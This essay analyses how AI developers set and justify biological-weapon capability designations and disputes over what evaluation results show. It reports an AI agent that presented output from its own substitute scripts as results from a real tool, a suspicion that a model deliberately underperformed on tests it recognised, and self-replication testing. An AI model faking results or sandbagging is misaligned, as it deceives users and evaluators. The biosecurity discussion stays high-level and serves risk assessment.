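Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial in which Anthropic asked participants to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. This is a substantial improvement over existing tools, which most biology tests don't measure. But participants only had to write a plan, not obtain a pathogen, keep it alive or grow it, so the trial couldn't show whether a better plan would get a novice any further in practice. Still, the result made it hard to argue that the model offered no help, which was enough to call for precaution under Anthropic's policy.

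Anthropic now calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. It has treated Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, like Claude Opus 5, as having reached only CB-1. If a model has not actually reached CB-1, treating it as though it has is a tolerable mistake because it errs on the side of caution. But a mistaken finding that a model has not reached CB-2 would leave a dangerous model with too little protection.

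### OpenAI's "High" designations

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy that links models' capabilities to safeguards. Under this policy, a model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met this definition and had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

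The test results were mixed and depended heavily on which people OpenAI compared the model with. On multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, every model tested beat the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%). On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, it did no better than its predecessors. All the models, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. OpenAI described its previous models as only "on the cusp" of High, so beating that average could not have shown whether a model had reached High.

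SecureBio also tested ChatGPT agent on ten very hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. If every question were equally hard, a model no better than o3 would get four or more right about 5% of the time, so the gain is probably real. But choosing questions that o3 usually got wrong favoured the new model, because some of o3's failures will have been bad luck. On a task about obtaining a pathogen, ChatGPT agent was partly successful and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. On another task, it could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real tool.

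Seven outside experts then each spent three to five hours with a version of the model without refusals. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts' most worrying finding therefore concerned people with more training than the novice in OpenAI's definition, but they also warned about persistent novices with resources.

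OpenAI did not base its decision on any one of these results, reasoning that recent improvements might each look minor but could together carry a model across the threshold. This is a good argument against waiting for a dramatic jump, because a company that checks only whether each new model is much better than the last can miss a large cumulative increase in capability. But the argument doesn't identify which step crossed the threshold, and a company could apply it to any model that slightly improves on one near the threshold.

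Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used the same wording about "definitive evidence" for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a life-science research model, uses firmer language. It reports that the biology evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and that OpenAI is "treating this launch as High", as it did for GPT-5.5, the general model from which it trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Two of the six evaluations have a stated cut-off. In one, the model must pick which of five similar proteins binds to a target, and OpenAI proposes 50% correct as the point of concern (guessing would give 20%). It argues that errors compound over a long project, so an attacker would need a fairly high success rate at each step. In the other, the model's DNA sequence designs compete with those from a freely available method. The cut-off is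 an 80% win rate, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short of it.

OpenAI designated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High despite that shortfall, and does not explain which results led to the designation. It does report that the model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology evaluation except one on virology. If GPT-5.5 belonged at High, its more specialised successor did too. That conclusion is based on evaluation results, but it is only as well supported by them as GPT-5.5's own designation was.

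OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate biology evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both models in the release "meet" the High threshold. He notes that since GPT-6 Astra, scores had fallen slightly on the High-level tests and risen slightly on the Critical-level tests. Among the outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains and losses but no distinct step change. Two leading experts in pandemic science used open-ended prompts to try to get ideas for new threats from the model. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their report that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios.

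Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. His evidence doesn't settle this, and a model that had improved little would produce much the same scores. In the earlier example of deliberate underperformance, a negative result left the probability at 6%, above the cost rule's 2% cut-off, so a developer who takes this possibility seriously needs safeguards after either result.

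The table sorts the designations by the reason that the developer gave.

| Model | Date | Developer's wording | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | "not yet determined" whether it needs ASL-3 | Inability to rule out |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | no "definitive evidence" | Inability to rule out, after a series of small gains |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | August 2025 | no "definitive evidence" | Inability to rule out |
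| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | evaluations "met our threshold" | Results, without saying which were decisive |
| GPT-5.6 (three models) | July 2026 | "treating" them as High | Unclear from the wording |
| GPT-6.2 (two models) | November 2026 | both "meet" the threshold | Results, on which outside testers differ |

### Verdicts that no stated result would change

The 2025 designations have a weakness that caution doesn't fix. OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent gives human baselines alongside the scores but doesn't explain which combination of scores would have put the model below High. Readers can check the scores but can't tell whether they justify the designation. The same evidence, in which one model scored above most experts and below their consensus, could have accompanied a decision not to designate it High.

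The developers can partly answer this. Anthropic's policy requires safeguards if the company can't show that the model is safe, so it doesn't need a result that proves danger. OpenAI defines High by what a novice could do in the world. No single quiz score corresponds to that, and a precise cut-off on a loosely related test might give a false impression of rigour. These are fair reasons for adding safeguards without a cut-off, but they don't settle what evidence would let a company remove them. Anthropic promised to reconsider if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, but did not describe the result that would prove it.

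The criticism is stronger when applied to conclusions about the next level up. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it also ruled out the need for stronger protections, and when OpenAI put GPT-Rosalind-5.5 at High, it also placed the model below Critical. Because these conclusions are reassuring, being vague about them can't be justified as precaution. OpenAI did give a recognisable reason for its conclusion about ChatGPT agent. Specialists tested whether the model could help design new threats, rated none of its attempts as Critical, and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources.

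For some newer tests, nobody has yet decided what a worrying score would be. Turner quotes a description of a Sequitur Research exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work by itself, including modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms, handling the samples and recovering from its own mistakes. The testers admit that they have no "indicative threshold" for concerning uplift. Another new test, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure how well the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI calls it exploratory. Trying out such tests before setting a cut-off is reasonable, and more honest than inventing a number, but until a cut-off exists, no score can count as a positive result or as reassurance.

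### When every new model gets the same label

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. If a developer labels every capable model High, along with nine out of ten harmless ones, the likelihood ratio of the label is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. A High label would then be almost no evidence that a new model is capable.

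The cost rule predicts this drift even if the models do not become more dangerous. Most of the cost of safeguards is in building them, so a company that has built them for one model can extend them to the next for less. If C falls from 1 to 0.2 and nothing else changes, the cut-off falls from 2% to 0.4%. The company should then protect models that it would have been right to leave unprotected a year earlier. A run of High designations may therefore be due as much to cheaper safeguards as to more dangerous models.

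The High label may also be accurate. Models have improved since ChatGPT agent, and perhaps all the recent ones could help a novice. OpenAI does not apply the label automatically either, since it judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached High in AI self-improvement. It adapts the safeguards to each model's capabilities, so two models with the same label may have different protections. A higher threshold can also distinguish between models when a lower one no longer does. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology by developing four representative scenarios. Anthropic made the same early start with ASL-3, and the Critical label will also stop distinguishing between models if OpenAI applies it to one after another because it cannot rule out that they meet the threshold.

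Readers could learn a good deal from whether OpenAI says it is "treating" a model as High or that the model "meets" the threshold, if the company used the two phrases consistently. It used both kinds of language for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

### The burden on legitimate science

A false alarm mostly harms biologists whose harmless questions resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic concedes that its ASL-3 measures may occasionally block legitimate queries. It tried to limit this by aiming the measures at long, connected sequences of help with weapons work rather than at single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

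SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives some figures for how well this sort of targeting works. The OpenAI model answered 99% of safe biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refused more than 90% of high-risk prompts. The burden on plainly harmless questions was therefore small. But the 99% figure is little evidence of the burden on dual-use questions, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, and many virologists work on such questions.

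The refusal rate also affects how much of the loss the safeguards prevent. If they prevented 66% of it, the cut-off in the example would be 1.5%. But an attacker can reword a refused question. If each rewording independently had a 66% chance of refusal, five attempts would produce at least one answer 87% of the time. Real refusals are less independent, one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and a company may notice and ban someone who keeps asking. Still, if determined attackers reduced the share of the loss prevented to 10%, the cut-off would rise to 10%. Precaution is harder to justify when safeguards are weak, because they burden legitimate users while doing little to stop attackers.

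OpenAI's main reply is to give approved scientists a less restricted model. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer sophisticated biology questions, although the model should still refuse requests that would meaningfully enable a biological weapon. OpenAI does not block suspicious answers in real time. It limits access to organisations that can show a legitimate research purpose, sound oversight and strong security, and monitors for abuse afterwards. The company has accepted a similar trade-off in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company admitted the stricter default limits on GPT-6.2 restrict some legitimate research into software flaws.

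Trusted access makes precaution less of a burden for a pharmaceutical company or a large university, which can easily meet its conditions. A competent researcher at a small institute with no formal governance process or enterprise-grade security will probably have to use the restricted model, whether or not the unrestricted one is dangerous.

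## The view that most positive results show knowledge short of a working capability

Some researchers think a positive result usually means only that the model knows a lot of biology or can do one step of a harmful project, because the test measures nothing more. To do harm, a person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and must notice and correct mistakes and complete every step. These researchers treat most positives as trace capability, or the ability to do one part of the task, until a test covers the rest.

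### Weak threat models and missing controls

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public evidence on two threat models, or accounts of how AI could lead to harm, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. In one, a chatbot helps people find information and plan an attack. In the other, specialised tools trained on biological data help people design more dangerous pathogens. They concluded that neither current chatbots nor current biological tools posed an immediate risk. Four of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop AI models, and most of the others worked for universities.

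Peppin and colleagues object that the chatbot threat model leaves out the later stages of an attack. In a biological attack, somebody forms an intention, has an idea, turns it into data such as a genome, makes a live organism from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. Information helps mainly with the early stages, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that measured how better information affects the later ones. They also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. If that is roughly right, a model that explains a protocol to everyone else removes one of several obstacles.

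The obstacles vary by pathogen, though. Peppin and colleagues rate the barrier to making a known bacterium as high, because it takes a lot of money and specialised experience with large genomes. They rate the barrier for a known virus as medium, because it takes only common cell-culture skills and basic equipment. The argument from missing skills is therefore weaker for viruses, which are also the usual worry in discussions of pandemics.

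Even for the early stages, a study can show uplift only if it compares people who have a chatbot with people who have only the internet. In one early study, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but no group had tried the task with only the internet. When the research institute RAND ran a similar exercise with 45 people and gave some teams only the internet, the teams with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. OpenAI found no significant uplift from GPT-4 among 100 people, half of them biology PhDs. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3, but it is unclear whether the difference was statistically significant.

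These results support the sceptics' view less than they seem to, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. If a chatbot doubled the share of people who produce a workable plan, from 20% to 40%, a trial with 50 people in each group would still find no significant difference about four times in ten. RAND compared teams rather than individuals, so it had even fewer independent results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends an equivalence test instead, which supports a claim of no uplift only if the data exclude every effect large enough to matter.

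They also want each trial to include a condition in which the model does the task alone. A participant can submit a plan the model wrote without understanding it, which isn't possible with laboratory work. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, participants with access to the model scored 63% on their written plans. If the model alone would have scored 60%, the participants added almost nothing, and the trial mostly measured how well the model writes plans.

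In the 2024 preprint of their biorisk review, Peppin and colleagues cited OpenAI's judgement that its o1 models posed "limited risk" because they could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. The published version instead cites Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to meet or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks, yet it reaches the same conclusion. Their argument gives benchmark scores little weight, so keeping the conclusion is consistent, but it also means that only evidence about the later stages could change their minds. They ask for such evidence and warn that it would be irresponsible to read their findings as a dismissal of the risk.

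### What developers' own tests leave out

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI developers had published about their biology tests. They asked how well the tests address the doubts of the people most sceptical of the risk.

The most common tests are sets of questions that a computer can grade, and some are much more informative than others. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error that the test's designers have inserted into a public laboratory protocol. A real attacker could download the correct protocol, so it isn't clear what the test measures. Many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark resemble science quiz questions. Ho and Berg rate SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test more highly. It has questions about how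 to rescue experiments that have gone wrong, which target tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have but rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, so a model that beats them offers something that is hard to get from an internet search.

The table shows how far the tests of mid-2025 covered the sceptics' main objections.

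| What sceptics say is missing | Test that bears on it | What the tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how that experts can put into words | Virology Capabilities Test | Whether a novice could use the answers |
| Manual skill learned by practice | None, since the tests and trials are text-based | Whether people do better in a laboratory |
| A laboratory, equipment and materials | Perhaps part of Anthropic's planning trial | Whether an attacker could get them without being noticed |
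| Repeated testing in the physical world | None | Whether a design on paper would work |

Ho and Berg also think the sceptics may overstate some of these obstacles. Expert virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than the others, and many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

Developers also publish so little about their tests that outsiders can't tell what the tests measure. In its planning trial, Anthropic set the level for "significant additional risk" at five times the score of the internet-only group. That group scored 25%, which puts the level at 125%. Anthropic did not state whether scores could exceed 100%, and if they could not, no result could have reached the level. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). This comparison of seven companies lists no human uplift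 trial for the other six, although it leaves out OpenAI's earlier study of GPT-4.

Ho and Berg conclude that the existing tests are not strong evidence that chatbots can help amateurs make biological weapons. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, because those tests couldn't rule out the danger.

### Comparing a model with the web

A model can give a correct and alarming answer that anyone could have found with a search engine. For Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts wrote scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and divided each into stages. Each stage came with a short summary of what a person could learn from the internet alone. The experts then questioned the model and judged whether its answers would help a particular kind of attacker more than the summary would.

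The evaluations showed little advantage for attackers with low or medium resources in any of the four domains. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mostly saved time by quickly combining public information, but its answers lacked practical detail and correct sequences of steps. The nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable, but contained little that was not already on the web. Outside testers who examined chemical and biological risks thought the model might save time for technically trained people. They rated its usefulness to people with less training as minimal and sometimes negative.

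Gemini 3 Pro had meanwhile improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks that includes ProtocolQA, but showed no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test. Google uses such benchmarks as rule-out evaluations, and the comparison with the web is one way to follow up a higher score.

This was Google's own assessment, from November 2025, of a model it wanted to release. The design could also bias the result in either direction. The baseline was a written summary, and a summary by someone who knows where to look may contain far more than a novice would find. In that case, the comparison understates how much the model would help a novice. But the experts who questioned the model knew what to ask, so they probably got more out of it than a novice would. A trial that randomly assigns novices to work with or without a model avoids both problems, and Google drew on early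 results from one such laboratory trial with an older Gemini model.

### A chain of ten steps

A person can succeed at most single steps of a task and still usually fail at the whole. Suppose a project has ten necessary steps, and a person with a model succeeds at each 80% of the time. If the steps are independent and allow no second try, the chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. This person would look competent on a test of any one step but would fail at nearly nine projects in ten.

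Retries greatly raise the chance of finishing. With two tries at each step, the chance of passing a step is 1 − 0.2^2, or 96%, and the chance of completing all ten is 66%. The table gives the chance of finishing for other values.

| Success rate per try | One try per step | Two tries per step | Three tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% | 52% |
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 92% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 99% |

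How often the person notices a failure determines whether the 11% or the 66% is closer to the truth. If they notice only half of their failures, and an unnoticed one ruins the project, two tries per step give a 28% chance of finishing. Error correction is therefore a separate capability, and a test that scores isolated answers doesn't measure it.

How much work a failure destroys also matters. If each try has an 80% chance of success, a person who can repeat a failed step until it works needs 12.5 tries on average to complete ten steps. If every failure instead ruins the material and sends them back to the first step, they need about 42. At two weeks per try, the first project takes about six months and the second about a year and seven months. Many software tasks resemble the first project because the earlier work is easy to copy, while some biological work resembles the second.

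Two further changes to the example weaken the sceptics' case. Real steps are rarely independent, because a skilled person tends to be good at most of them. If half of the people succeed at 95% of steps and the other half at 65%, the average is still 80%, but with one try per step about 31% of projects succeed, nearly all of them in the skilled half. Small improvements also compound. If a model raises the success rate on every step from 80% to 90%, the chance of finishing with one try per step rises from 11% to 35%, although a test of any single step would show an improvement of only ten percentage points.

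The sceptics have a better case when one step is very hard. If nine of the ten steps always succeed and the tenth succeeds 2% of the time, the whole project succeeds 2% of the time, and no improvement on the nine easy steps can raise that rate. Sceptics about biology usually have such a bottleneck in mind, and their argument is much stronger if they can identify it than if they only point out that there are many steps.

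The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar gap between components and the whole task in tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. Success on the component tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but the institute still judged at the time that a model was unlikely to succeed at the whole task under real-world conditions.

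The chain calculation shows how both findings could be true, and why the second may not remain true. If a task has five independent steps and a model gets one try at each, a 5% success rate per step gives it about a one in three million chance of completing the task. A rate of 60% gives 8%, and a rate of 90% would give 59%. This is only an illustration, because the institute's figures are averages over separate tasks rather than rates for consecutive steps. But anyone who counted only complete successes would have seen almost none during the rise to 60%, and could then see many within a short time. Self-replication also requires no manual skill, so better models could in principle perform every missing step.

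### When the missing step arrives

A missing step is a reason for doubt only until a later model can supply it. Google's later assessments show how quickly answers can improve between models. In November 2025, Google described Gemini 3 Pro's answers in the four weapons domains as accurate and "occasionally actionable". By February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) described the newer model's answers as "highly accurate and actionable", although still not novel, complete or detailed enough at critical stages. The newer model remained below the alert threshold.

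Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes its conclusion that Google cannot rule out that the model without its safeguards is "approaching" the capability threshold for biological information. That is weaker than reaching the threshold, and Mowshowitz complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant. Still, within a year Google went from finding that a model fell short to being unable to rule out that a later one was getting close. A developer that dismisses a positive result because of a gap in the model's abilities should therefore test for that gap again in each new model.

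The sceptics' treatment of saved time can also be challenged, because uplift includes speed. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio of performance with the model to performance without it, and performance can be measured as work per minute. By that standard, Google found uplift in Gemini 3 Pro but judged it too small to add severe harm.

How much a model helps an attacker by saving time depends on which stage it shortens. Suppose an attempt to make a pathogen takes twelve months, including one month of reading and eight of failed experiments, and has a 10% chance of success. If a model cuts the reading to a day, the reading goes about thirty times faster, but the attempt still takes eleven months. With or without the model, an attacker with two years can make two full attempts, with a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. If the model instead halves the time spent on failed experiments,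 an attempt takes eight months, the attacker can make three, and the chance rises to 27%.

Gemini 3 Pro saved time mostly by combining public information, which is closer to reading than to working through failed experiments. This supports the sceptics' interpretation of this result. That interpretation would be harder to defend for a model that did much better at troubleshooting, especially if the user is a trained person who already has a laboratory and the manual skill to apply the advice.

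## The view that positive results reveal real and often understated capability

SecureBio takes positive results more seriously than the sceptics do. Its *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* points out that much laboratory work is finding out why an experiment failed, and that the answer often comes from colleagues because no textbook has it. On this view, a model that diagnoses such failures better than specialists is useful to an attacker as well as to a scientist. Proponents add that a standard test seldom draws out everything a model can do, so its real capability is probably higher than its score suggests.

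### The Virology Capabilities Test

The main evidence for the first claim is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology experiment, usually with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test focuses on methods with both peaceful and harmful uses and leaves out material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

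SecureBio recruited 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience to write the questions. They submitted more than 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer with a web search.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, SecureBio also tested about three dozen leading virologists for comparison, giving each questions from the specialities they had named. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, about twice the experts' average of 22.1%, and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

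The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this delay as a reason for more rigorous testing before release.

Scores have risen since. The table combines SecureBio's original results with its later results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Grok scores come from the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which reports xAI's tests of its own models.

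| Model | VCT score | Share of virologists outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | not reported |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | not reported |

Hindustan Times reports that the latest models of spring 2026 score 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. But GPT-5.5's 52.0% was the highest score SecureBio had recorded by April 2026, so the newspaper's figures probably come from tests with a different set-up. SecureBio runs every model in an identical configuration, but xAI's results were produced outside that system, so the 13-point gap between Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol may be due as much to the set-up as to the models. xAI places Grok 4.6 below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge and expects it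 to give a trained person only limited help.

The experts' low average also needs explaining. The answer key for each question is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at identifying this consensus than it had expected, and that models are good at it because they have learned from the writing of many experts. Matching a consensus is a slightly different skill from being right, and an experienced virologist who disagrees with the key may be right. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which the models consistently disagreed with the key.

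The scoring can also make the gap look larger than it is. SecureBio's multiple-response format gives a model credit only if it selects all the correct answers. If each question has five statements to judge, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time, and someone who manages 85% gets it right 44% of the time. On these illustrative assumptions, o3 could double the experts' score by being moderately better on each statement.

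Still, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 also outscored every expert on two other tests, one on molecular biology and one on the human pathogens that most worry specialists. On the pathogen test, it scored 64.7% and refused only 0.1% of the questions. The tests have similar designs and require overlapping knowledge, so the results aren't independent confirmation, but they make it unlikely that the VCT result is a fluke of its 322 questions.

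### Why a score can be too low

Underelicitation is a test's failure to draw out a model's best performance. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes scores as typically lower bounds on capability, because a motivated user with time and money can probably get more from a model than a standard test does. It names several causes of underelicitation, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

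The best evidence on prompts, tools and repeated attempts comes from software tasks, where GPT-4 Turbo made large gains in Barnett and Thiergart's example. Gains on a virology question would probably be smaller, because a user can't check a diagnosis as quickly as an exploit. Web access may also add little, because SecureBio removed the questions that a web search could answer.

The case for further training is mostly about what attackers could do. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that prompting alone may miss a model's worst-case capability, especially if anyone can download and retrain the model. It also warns that a model that recognises the extra training as a test may hide what it can do.

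Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that models seem increasingly aware of being tested, and SecureBio considers the problem unsolved. But a model can recognise a test and still do its best, and models that outscore every virologist on the VCT have not hidden enough ability to look harmless.

Refusals are easier to measure. On World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 56.2% on the rest. Counting the refusals as wrong answers would lower its score to about 47%. The 56.2% figure could be too high if the refused questions were harder than the others.

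Some refusals also contain help with the refused task. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a set of dual-use protein-design tasks, the model often declined, proposed a safer alternative, and partly solved the original task by working on that alternative. On one task it stated a refusal in every run and still earned credit. An evaluator who automatically scored these refusals as zero would underestimate what a user could learn from the model.

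Scores can also overstate capability. A model can memorise the answers if test questions leak into its training data, and it may learn the patterns that test writers tend to follow. A score is a lower bound on capability only if the evaluator has ruled out such problems.

Underelicitation helps explain why tests miss dangerous models, but it is weaker evidence that a positive result is correct. Suppose that a quick test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and that thorough elicitation raises these figures to 95% and 30%. As before, the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10%.

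| Elicitation | Probability after a negative | Probability after a positive |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 4.7% | 40% |
| Thorough | 0.8% | 26% |

Thorough elicitation makes a negative result much more reassuring. In this example it also makes a positive one weaker evidence of danger, because it helps many harmless models pass. How much weaker depends on how many harmless models are close to passing, which nobody has measured. Still, this effect gives evaluators a reason to worry more about a model that passes with a plain prompt than about one that reaches the same score after weeks of tuning.

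A genuine positive is still a lower bound, but only on the skill that the test measures. A better prompt might raise a VCT score from 54% to 70%, but the higher score would still measure only how well the model answers written questions about failed experiments.

### SecureBio's ordering of evidence

In response to the complaint that tests don't measure real harm, SecureBio ranks evidence in four tiers. The weakest is theoretical argument, such as reasoning from the history of failed weapons programmes. Evaluations are stronger, and uplift studies in real laboratories are stronger still. The most conclusive evidence would be an attack or near miss involving AI.

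SecureBio claims that evaluations are the best evidence that is also cheap, repeatable and comparable between models. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. An uplift study with enough participants costs millions, so researchers might repeat one every year but not for every new model. SecureBio compares evaluations to laboratory experiments on a new drug, which come between a theory of how the drug works and a full clinical trial.

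SecureBio expects the first people to carry out an AI-assisted attack to be almost capable of it without AI. If so, investigators would struggle to show, even after an attack, that the AI's help was decisive.

The ranking is sensible, but being cheap and repeatable doesn't make a test valid. Repeating a test reduces random error but doesn't fix a mismatch between the test and the harm. For example, SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3% after at least ten runs. If the 322 questions are a random sample of the problems virologists meet, the 95% margin is about 5.5 percentage points. Neither margin includes the difference between answering a question and making a virus, which could be far larger. SecureBio calls the link between scores and potential harm "poorly understood".

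The ranking can also count against a positive result. If a model does well on the VCT but a large uplift study finds no benefit from using the model, the study is the better evidence by SecureBio's own standard. SecureBio responds that a study can miss a real effect if it recruits the wrong participants, sets the wrong tasks or ends too soon, and that its results may become outdated as newer models appear. These are good reasons not to treat such a study as proof of safety, but they don't make the VCT score evidence of uplift.

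SecureBio's last argument is that people who dismiss evaluations altogether are asking for better evidence than the field can practically produce at the pace developers release models. This supports using evaluations to make decisions, particularly where missing a danger is far worse than a false alarm. But a positive result isn't stronger evidence just because a better test would be impractical.

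### The dispute over hands-on knowledge

The sceptics' best-known objection is that making a pathogen requires tacit knowledge, but SecureBio's researchers think this is less of a barrier than it seems. Jasper Götting, a virologist who helped to lead the VCT project, told Transformer that people call this knowledge tacit because it is scattered and they need years of experience to remember it all. He thinks a model can retain it without that experience because it was trained on the papers, patents and forum posts that contain it.

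Donoughe gives a more general reason in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*. He led SecureBio's AI group, which found that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how far they agree with one another and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He infers that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, although he says it is an open empirical question how much of it nobody can write down. SecureBio also had a laboratory robot follow an AI-generated protocol, and the robot assembled DNA. This removes the need for manual skill at one step, but a person still has to obtain the robot and complete the other steps.

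Ho and Berg, who are otherwise cautious about written tests, think anyone who saw tacit knowledge in general as the obstacle should take the high VCT scores as evidence that part of that obstacle is gone, because manual skill is only one kind of tacit knowledge.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this reasoning defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that an expert could write down if asked. Some skills are unconscious, so the expert doesn't know they matter. Others belong to a team and disappear when the team breaks up. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera likewise stresses the muscle and sense memory that people acquire from a mentor at the bench.

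Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists in Russia designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took three more years, and the whole effort took five.

The example is strong evidence that a protocol is not enough, even for trained people with good facilities. It is weaker evidence about how much a model that answers questions could help, because the staff spent most of those years on trial and error, which a good adviser might shorten. It also concerns industrial-scale production. Someone who wanted to release a contagious virus might need only a small amount, so the difficulties at Stepnogorsk may have little bearing on that threat.

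The VCT can't settle the dispute because it can't measure tacit knowledge in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's sense. Any knowledge that fits into a question with a written answer is no longer tacit. The test does show that virologists can write down more of their practical knowledge than many of them supposed, and that models have much of what they can write down.

### Whether a novice could use the answers

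A person needs some expertise to ask a good troubleshooting question. SecureBio partly accepts this objection, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, where the VCT starts. That may be true, but the VCT doesn't test it, because each question already contains a clear description of the experiment and often a useful picture, whereas a beginner has to work out which details matter. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai also notes that the test covers only single exchanges, not a long conversation.

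One result suggests that novices get only part of the help a model could give them. Hindustan Times reports that novices who took the VCT with the aid of models scored 28%, compared with 55% to 61% for the latest models alone. The novices did better than the average virologist, which supports SecureBio's position, but they scored only about half as high as the models. If the novices used older models, they may have missed less help than this gap suggests.

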